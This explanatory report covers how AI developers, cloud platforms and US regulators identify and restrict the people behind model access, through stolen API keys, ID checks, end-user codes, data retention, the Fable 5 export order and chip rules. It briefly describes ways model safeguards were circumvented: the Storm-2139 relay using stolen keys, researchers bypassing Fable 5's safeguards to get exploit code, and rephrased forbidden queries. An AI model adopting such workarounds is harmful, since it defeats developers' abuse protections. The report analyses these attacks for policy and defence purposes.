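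Developers and sellers were not clearly separate groups. Microsoft's post describes the four people it named in February 2025 as the primary developers, but its diagram shows one as a creator and the other three as providers. The complaint calls both developers and sellers "Infrastructure Provider Defendants". It distinguishes more carefully among users, accusing four of making harmful images and saying that three others gained unlawful access but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

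Microsoft says it learned the defendants' identities through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand records from the other, and often from outside companies. The operation relied on an Amazon server, a connection through the internet company Cloudflare, code-sharing sites and registered domains. Any of these services might have had useful account records, but Microsoft does not say in its complaint which of them supplied any. The relay also logged users' prompts and saved their images to the Amazon server.

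Some clues came from the group itself. After the seizure, people on channels that Microsoft was monitoring began to guess who the unnamed defendants were. One wrote that "Fiz", a defendant in Iran, had leaked his own name on code-sharing sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. People trying to shift the blame are not reliable witnesses, so Microsoft would have needed to check these leads against other records.

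Microsoft withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Its claims about the others are still allegations, because the order to seize the website was not a judgment on what each person had done.

Microsoft also found that "cg-dot" had adapted the relay for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Google, with its own records, would be much better placed than Microsoft to confirm whose keys they were and what anyone had done with them.

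Identifying people took longer than disabling the keys. Microsoft says that replacing the stolen keys ended their use after September 2024, five months before it named anyone. But it also alleges in its complaint that the fraud continued until at least January 2025, and that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more keys.

### When the account holder did not send the requests

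An investigation that stopped at the API key would have blamed the customers whose keys Storm-2139 had stolen. Microsoft's complaint describes a review process that should reduce this risk. Software flags suspicious content and patterns, and an authorised employee may check them. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or repeated. Azure normally stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but some customers have permission to turn this off, which leaves both Microsoft and the customer with less evidence.

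*Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises an anonymous post from November 2026 on the technology forum Hacker News, which described a much shorter process. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. They said the company trained no models but ran automated tests whenever it changed its AI settings. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message or answer questions in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later. There is no way to tell whether the story is true.

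Such tests could plausibly look like distillation, because both involve sending many similar requests automatically and saving the answers. Several people in the discussion suggested a leaked key instead. Cornelißen notes that customers often accidentally expose keys in published code or apps, and that Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts.

To rebut the charge, the company would first need to know which requests had caused it. If Anthropic supplied their times, API keys and network addresses, the company could compare them with its own records:

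- If the requests matched its scheduled tests, it could show Anthropic the test software and its history of changes.
- If they came from an address the company had never used, someone had probably stolen a key.
- If they came from one of the company's own customers, it would need records that identified that customer.

Cornelißen recommends separate keys for tests and normal operations, with logs of what caused each batch of requests. Even good records couldn't prove that a company had never trained a model on the saved answers, but the company could use them to explain the activity that looked suspicious. An aggregator might struggle to explain such activity within 24 hours if it had to get the records from a customer that was itself a reseller.

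False accusations could be common even with an accurate detector, because most customers are not copying anything. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's million accounts are distilling its model. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 900 guilty accounts and 999 innocent ones. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic does not publish error rates for its detectors. Human review and evidence from other companies could remove many mistakes, but sharing a wrong accusation could also cause the customer to lose access elsewhere.

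The advisory also recommends subtly changing the answers to suspected distillers. CyberInsider reports that this could include sending their requests to less capable models when the company is highly confident that they are distilling. An innocent customer can appeal against a ban, but might never find out why the answers got worse. If the customer bought access through an honest reseller, a fingerprint test might lead them to blame the reseller for a substitution that the model's developer made.

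## How AI companies identify the users behind their business customers

Investigators can trace a request only if somebody kept a record of who was behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some of their direct customers for government ID and company documents. They ask for much less about the people those customers serve, usually just an optional code for each user.

### What direct customers have to prove

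Anthropic asks only some customers for photo ID and a selfie. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may do so when customers try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The organisation check appears to be newer, since the announcement TechRadar quoted in April 2026 mentioned only identity verification.

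OpenAI started a year earlier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes Verified Organization, a process in which customers showed a government ID to unlock advanced models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company now has separate checks for people and businesses. The check for people is much like Anthropic's. For the business check, a company gives its registered name and address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax number, official documents and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official records. Some products require both checks, but companies that want to advertise with OpenAI need only the business check.

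Each person can pass OpenAI's identity check for only one account or organisation, so a transfer station that wanted 40 verified accounts would need 40 people to pass the check. Anthropic's help page lists no such limit. Customers who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had, so the check protects only particular models and features.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) require developers to be at least 18 and forbid them to use the API in any service that under-18s are likely to use. A homework app for schoolchildren would break these terms even if its developer had identified every child. The developer has to work out how old the app's users are, because Google never deals with them.

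### Companies owned from unsupported regions

A passport check doesn't show who owns a company, and Chinese companies were using subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the restrictions to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a region where Anthropic doesn't allow Claude, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

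Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could end up serving the military. Subsidiaries could also use Claude's answers to train competing models.

Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives 36%, which is under the 50% limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to calculate indirect ownership, though its broader ban on control would probably cover this firm. It is less clear whether the rules cover a Singapore firm owned entirely by one Chinese citizen, because the 50% test refers to companies, not people.

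Anthropic also doesn't explain how it finds out who owns a business customer. Its list of what organisations need for verification does not include ownership records. In countries with good public registers, Anthropic may be able to find the shareholders from a registration number, but elsewhere it would have to rely on the customer's word or its own research.

### How an end-user identifier works

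To tell its customers' users apart, OpenAI relies on a code that it calls a safety identifier. In the homework app, it would work like this:

1. The student opens an account, and the app gives it an internal number.
2. The app puts that number, or the student's email address, through a hash function. This always turns the same input into the same scrambled string, perhaps "c7e1" (real ones are longer).
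3. The app attaches c7e1 to each of the student's requests. OpenAI does not carry the code over from one session to the next, so the app has to send it again every time.
4. If OpenAI flags c7e1, the app can look up which student it belongs to. OpenAI has no record that would let it do the same.

OpenAI advises customers to hash usernames and email addresses to avoid sending it identifying information. But a plain hash of an email address can still identify a user, because anyone who already has the address can hash it the same way and check for a match. OpenAI has the addresses of ChatGPT users. There is no sign that it checks for matches, but an app can prevent this by hashing a random account number instead.

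OpenAI gives its customers a good reason to send these codes. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious activity passes a certain threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation if it has sent no codes. If the organisation has sent codes, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

The rules for biology and chemistry are stricter in one respect. OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's code completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one. An app that thought its student was innocent could restore access by assigning a new code. But OpenAI also tells apps to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and a new code would let the student back in just as a new account would.

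OpenAI can't check the codes because it receives only the strings, and the app decides what they stand for:

| What the app sends | What OpenAI sees | What is really happening |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting code per account | Separate users with separate histories | Usually the same, unless somebody has two accounts |
| One code for everybody | One extremely busy user | Many people share the code |
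| A new code for every session | Many users who never come back | Some of them are the same person |

Some of these patterns would look odd, since one person is unlikely to ask questions day and night in a dozen languages. But an honest app that lets people try it without logging in could produce the pattern in the last row, because OpenAI recommends session IDs for such visitors. OpenAI would have to inspect the app's records to be sure.

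A dishonest intermediary loses little when OpenAI blocks a code the intermediary made up, because it can send a different one with its next request. OpenAI's main protection is that it can cut off the whole organisation's access after repeated violations.

At least one Google service, the Live API for live audio, lacked such a code when a developer posted an undated *Feature request* on Google's forum. The developer's customers used the API to speak to Gemini from their phones. The developer said Google could act only against the whole project, so one abusive caller put every customer's access at risk. Google may have added a code since then.

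### Cybersecurity models that customers may not resell

OpenAI forbids resale of its most sensitive cybersecurity tools, which it offers through a vetted-access programme called Daybreak. The programme has two tiers. With Daybreak Blue, some of OpenAI's general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as looking for flaws in a company's own code. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for work such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

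Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that helps prove who is signing in). Red is for organisations. Its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and works only from approved network addresses.

The programme is also called Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* sets out its contract terms. Customers may give access only to their own staff, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise in writing. OpenAI approves specific end-user IDs, which are optional elsewhere, along with the customer's API keys. A customer that suspects unauthorised use must report it immediately. If somebody uses its credentials in breach of the contract and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't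 apply.

Security companies that want to use these models for their own clients can apply to a partner programme. OpenAI lets them either build limited functions into a product or have their trained staff operate the model and give the client the results. ITPro reports that only the partner has direct access to the model. A client might receive a list of flaws and fixes but could not send its own requests to the model.

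This removes the anonymous user at the end of the chain without requiring companies to pass identity documents to one another. It would not work for a general aggregator, whose customers pay to send whatever requests they like, and it does not stop an approved employee from misusing the model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

### Who holds the records on each route

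When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform or an aggregator, the company that wrote the rules may not be the one that enforces them. The table compares the main ways to get access to Claude.

| Route | Who holds the customer's account | Who monitors for abuse | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts, answers and any end-user code |
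| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS, for billing and identity | Anthropic | Prompts, answers and any end-user code |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No prompts or answers |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google | Prompts that Google retains stay with Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Not specified in Anthropic's retention policy | Not specified in Anthropic's retention policy |
| OpenRouter, when it sends the request straight to Anthropic | OpenRouter | Anthropic, though OpenRouter can cancel a customer's key | Prompts, answers and a hashed code for the user or the whole account |

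Anthropic requires AWS to ask first-time users of its models on Bedrock how they plan to use them. One form can cover all of an organisation's linked accounts, and access begins as soon as the customer submits it, without a prior review. Customers who connect through an alternative entry point called bedrock-mantle don't have to fill in the form, even though AWS also offers Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, there. They still need an AWS account and a valid means of payment.

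Google Cloud customers must follow Anthropic's terms when they use Claude, and Google Cloud enforces those terms with its own abuse-monitoring systems. For models that Google classes as advanced AI, customers must also accept a safety addendum. An organisation's administrators can stop other staff from accepting it, but this doesn't identify the people who later send requests.

Microsoft monitors use of the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. But for Claude on Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic's policy says only that customers set data retention separately for each Azure subscription.

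OpenRouter lets organisations register the codes they use for their own customers. This helps keep usage records in order but doesn't help OpenRouter identify the users. Registration doesn't create a login or involve an identity check, and if an organisation marks a user as inactive, that user's requests still go through.

Codes may be somewhat easier to match when they come through Vercel. If one model is unavailable and Vercel sends the request to another company's model, it includes the same code. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore receive identical codes for the same student in the same app, and could compare blocked codes without learning the student's name.

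### The dispute over customers' prompts

Business customers have objected most strongly to letting the model's developer see their work. The dispute began in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, even for customers whose data it had previously agreed not to keep.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only when many requests are viewed together. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Each version may look like an ordinary failed attempt on its own.

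On Bedrock, customers at first had to let AWS send their inference data to Anthropic, whose staff could review it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the models and the new setting appeared at the same time, without warning to customers' security teams. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between customers and model developers. One healthcare customer had a contract that allowed AWS to process patients' data, but no contract that covered Anthropic.

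Bedrock and other intermediaries also have a commercial reason to tell Anthropic as little as possible about their customers, even if they have nothing to hide. Anthropic sells Claude directly as well as through intermediaries, so a cloud platform or aggregator that shared its customers' names and prompts would be helping a competitor for the same business.

AWS suspended both models three days after their release because of a US export order. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them. Anthropic receives none of them. The old data-sharing setting still exists, but turning it on no longer shares anything.

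In September 2026 Anthropic announced a broader solution, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the plan, a business can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses them for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks, and allowed eligible ones to use the models without data retention until the system was ready. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

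This should work well for a bank, which knows its employees and wants to hear about a stolen key. It would work badly for a transfer station or a front company, because the warnings would go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic therefore has to be careful about which businesses qualify, especially as it plans to support services that other companies build on Claude. Keeping each customer's logs separate may also make it harder to notice a campaign spread across several customers.

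### Privacy and exclusion

Individuals have less bargaining power than banks, and they have to reveal more in the identity checks. A person's ID and selfie can link their name to everything they ask an AI model, including questions about their health or legal problems. A leak could also expose them to identity theft.

Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm people's identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. Its contractor, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them. It may have to disclose them if it receives a valid legal demand. The help page gives no retention period and refers readers to the privacy policy.

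Leaving the images with a contractor means fewer companies store them but makes the contractor a more attractive target. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum mention Persona too, so a single breach could affect customers of both companies.

The checks also exclude legitimate users who don't have the right documents. Both companies reject digital IDs, photocopies and expired documents, and OpenAI accepts only IDs from the countries and territories it supports.

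Even people with valid documents can be denied access. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer describes submitting a Chinese-language Taiwanese national ID for an OpenAI account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked the developer out. The developer changed the account name to match their passport but could not try again. In another forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reports passing the ID check but still being refused entry to OpenAI's security programme. Support staff said they could not find out why.

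Two complaints are too few to show how often this happens, but they are consistent with OpenAI's stated policy that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it will not explain a decision further. Some customers may be able to retry or appeal, depending on the product. Anthropic's policy is more lenient, since customers get several attempts and can then ask a person to review the case.

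### Whether the checks changed behaviour

There is little evidence that the checks have reduced abuse. Neither company's guidance gives figures for how many abusive accounts the checks stopped or how many honest customers gave up. Resold access was still very cheap in October 2026, six months after Anthropic introduced its photo-ID and selfie checks. The copying campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also took place after the checks began.

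The checks may still have had some effect. Anthropic asks only some users to verify, and resellers may be using accounts that it hasn't asked. Some people now take the checks on behalf of others, which suggests that verified accounts have become more valuable and that the checks therefore hinder some buyers. Comparing the black-market prices of verified and unverified accounts over time would be a good test. If the gap stayed at a few dollars, the checks would add little to a large reseller's costs.

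The effect of the ownership rule is even harder to assess. Anthropic has not published how many subsidiaries lost access. Alibaba's campaign shows that a determined company can get around Anthropic's restrictions, but Alibaba was already barred as a Chinese company before the rule took effect, so its case does not show how many overseas subsidiaries stopped using Claude because of the rule.

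## US government rules on who may reach models and computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own identity checks and can change them, but the US government can make access rules compulsory, and has tried to at several points in the resale chain. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In June 2026, it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Since 19 November 2026, it has restricted the supply of chips to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

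### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it to defend against cyberattacks.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included "deemed exports", in which the law treats a company's transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's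 home country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says several weaker models could do the same.

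The government's side described the problem as much more serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a congressional committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. However, Anthropic says researchers at the same center tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is hard to judge whether the order was justified without seeing the evaluation.

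### Why Anthropic shut the models to everyone

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers within hours. It said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter applied both to exports abroad and to foreign persons inside the United States. For individuals, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. If answering a prompt counts as an export, the order would have applied like this:

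| User | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in Ohio | No | Neither abroad nor a foreign person |
| French citizen in Ohio with a green card | No | Permanent residents are not foreign persons |
| French student in Ohio on a visa | Yes | A foreign person inside the United States |
| American citizen in Paris | Probably yes | The letter covered every destination abroad |

A network address might show whether a user was in Ohio or Paris, but not whether she was the French student or one of her American neighbours. A passport check would identify the student as French, but it would also turn away the green-card holder. Anthropic had asked only some of its direct users for ID, and it had at most a code for people who came through an app or an aggregator.

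Limiting the models to American companies would not have solved the problem either, because those companies employ foreigners, and the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the order made it very hard to offer the model even within the United States, because Anthropic would have had to verify who the end users were.

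Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. An outage that affected American customers made the order look more disruptive. Anthropic's explanation is still convincing. The company could perhaps have checked a few thousand people by hand, but it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions, and the order took effect immediately.

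### What happened to cloud platforms and apps

Lutnick addressed the letter only to Anthropic, but the shutdown reached resellers the same day. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS says Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, three days after adding it. Other Claude models continued to work on both services.

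A complete shutdown is much easier to enforce through intermediaries than a nationality rule, because each intermediary only has to turn off one model. The shutdown also ended unofficial access, because transfer stations had no working Fable 5 to relay. If Anthropic had blocked only the users it knew to be foreign, people abroad could still have reached the model through pooled accounts that appeared to belong to Americans.

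A lasting nationality rule would have been difficult for any business with the model built into its software. In its client advice *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that businesses might have to control automated requests as well as direct logins. A foreign employee who had never opened Claude could reach it through a sales program or a coding tool. Software that automatically adopts the newest model could start sending requests to a restricted one without anyone noticing. The firm advised clients to look for the restricted models in their software's settings and backup routes, and to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to those models.

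The homework app described earlier would have had to ask its students about their citizenship and immigration status or switch to another model, and most apps would presumably have switched.

It was also unclear who would have been responsible for a mistake. If an American app sent a French student's question to Fable 5 through a cloud platform, the illegal exporter might have been the app, the platform or Anthropic. Reddie calls this a grey area in which neither companies nor governments know where responsibility lies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two readings of the order. On the broad reading, any company that lets foreigners use AI remotely, or employs them to maintain its AI systems, might need a licence. On the narrow reading, the government was concerned only with models that could help carry out cyberattacks.

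### How access returned

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter.

The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It probably left out many earlier users. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), and on 30 June Anthropic was still trying to restore access for the rest of the programme, including its international members.

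The list avoided the nationality problem because the government approved organisations instead of individuals. Anthropic could recognise an approved organisation by its account, and no longer had to know which of that organisation's employees were foreign. This is practical for a hundred or so companies and agencies that use the model themselves, but it would not work for an aggregator or a consumer app, which does not know who its users are.

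The general public still could not use Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both models, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of this helped Anthropic identify foreign users, which the government no longer required it to do.

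Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July and said access through the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock the same day.

The episode may still affect who gets access to later models. An executive order signed in June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers can share a model with the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. If companies follow the process for fear of another letter, it is not entirely voluntary. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

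### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The order would be lawful only if the Commerce Department has authority over what Anthropic was doing. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

The clearest candidate for export control is the model's weights, which would let somebody run their own copy. But Anthropic's users never receive the weights, so this control would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate to justify blocking all use. Finally, it could treat any use of the running model as an export, but this has the least support in existing rules.

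BIS had taken the opposite position for years. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that, in a 2016 rule, BIS said "potential access" to technology was not enough to count as releasing it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights or the code.

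The government's best reply is that a model can be copied through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. The essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic's accounts of copying campaigns suggest that distillation works on an industrial scale. Still, those campaigns justify limiting bulk copying more than they justify preventing a student from asking one question.

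The legal grounds in the letter also fit the order poorly. One was a rule on military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadians. The other was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the Act's requirements for public notice and consultation with other agencies. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

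Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. BIS withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule. BIS said it did so because the risks had changed, so it did not concede that it lacked the power to impose them.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The June order required Anthropic to act on information it did not have. The Commerce Department had already proposed a way to collect similar information, though from cloud customers rather than users of AI models. Its proposal of 29 January 2024 would have made American cloud providers identify foreign customers in much the same way as banks do:

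1. The provider finds out whether the customer is foreign, or has a foreign beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is a person who holds at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it.
2. If so, the provider collects names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, and the network addresses from which the customer uses the account.
3. The provider verifies the identities with documents or other evidence. If it can't, it follows written rules on whether to refuse, restrict or close the account.
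4. The provider keeps the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, and certifies to the department every year that it is following its procedures.

The proposal extended these duties to resellers. An American reseller would have counted as a provider and needed its own programme. An American company that supplied a foreign reseller would have had to ensure that the reseller identified its customers. The department could have asked for a copy of the reseller's procedures, and the supplier would have had to cut off a reseller that failed to follow them. The reseller could have kept its customers' names to itself, so the supplier would not necessarily have learned who they were.

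Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks. A provider with a strong programme for detecting abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that the checks would be expensive and that serious criminals would get around them with stolen identities or American front companies. They also warned that honest foreign customers might switch to providers outside the United States, that collecting so much data could conflict with European privacy law, and that an American company has little control over how a foreign reseller treats its customers. The trade in verified Claude accounts supports the objection about evasion, although a check that criminals can evade may still raise their costs. The objection about resellers is weaker, because a supplier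 can stop supplying a reseller that keeps no records, even if it can't supervise every sale.

The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, such as rented servers. It would not have identified people who use Claude through a cloud platform, because sending prompts to a hosted model doesn't let them run their own software. But it would have covered many of the servers that transfer stations rent. The relays whose traffic Team Cymru measured were mostly in the United States, so American hosting companies or their resellers would have had to identify the foreign businesses that rented them.

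The department does not appear to have issued a final version, so cloud providers have no general duty to follow these steps. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reseller checks and the reports on AI training. The identity checks on direct customers had been called for by an earlier order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term. The department would therefore have a firmer basis today for reviving those identity checks than for reviving the reseller checks.

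The Bureau of Industry and Security has since introduced a narrower requirement in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Companies that want a licence for certain chip exports must carry out know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The requirement applies only to these companies, not to every cloud provider.

### Who is behind a company that rents chips

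Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often go abroad to rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to an office in another country. But according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore use the chips in someone else's data centre without a licence.

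The new rule is meant to close this gap by preventing customers from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence under the rule if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. In US export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it can't safely ignore warning signs.

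These invented customers of a data centre in Malaysia show how far the test looks behind the company that signs the contract:

| Customer | Does its use count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent company in Singapore | No | No headquarters or parent in a listed country |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Its ultimate parent is in China |
| Singapore reseller that rents to a Chinese company | Probably, if the supplier knows | The computing power is "for" the Chinese company |
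| Singapore company owned by one Chinese citizen | Probably not | It has no parent company in China |

Anthropic's ownership rule may have the same gap as the last case. A Chinese company could also set up a business abroad that appeared to be independent. The supplier, which may be two or three steps away from the customer, would then have to find out who really controlled that business.

### How much computing is "significant"

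The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the calculation is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. That is far below the tens of thousands of chips developers use to train leading models, but well above what a student or small company would normally rent.

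The rule adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. Three sites that each provided 5,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies would exceed the limit if they were linked, because their total would be 15,000,000, but not if they were unconnected. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers from listed countries separate.

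The rule also covers later changes in a data centre's customers. A data centre might buy chips for Indian customers and start renting them to a Chinese company a year later. If that took it over the limit, it would need a licence at that point, even if the original supplier had done nothing wrong. Data centres that already exceeded the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they may face restrictions on future chip supplies.

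BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could change. The rule is too new for there to be any evidence of its effects.

### Hosted models and pending legislation

The November rule probably does not apply to ordinary requests to a hosted model, because it requires a licence for moving chips. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not entirely reverse it. The rule also seems not to cover US data centres that buy their chips domestically, because the licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries. American servers handle much of the use of American models, so a transfer station could send them any number of requests without changing whether a chip supplier needs a licence.

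A very large customer of a model running abroad is a harder case. If a Chinese company sent a Malaysian data centre enough requests to keep 1,000 chips busy, BIS could argue that the data centre was providing it with significant computing power. But customers of a hosted model share chips, and their use changes by the minute, so it would be hard to tell when one had crossed the limit.

The same rule also removed an export-control category for model weights, which could have covered some AI models. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Because the category covered only the weights, it did not clearly apply to people who just sent prompts, even before it was removed.

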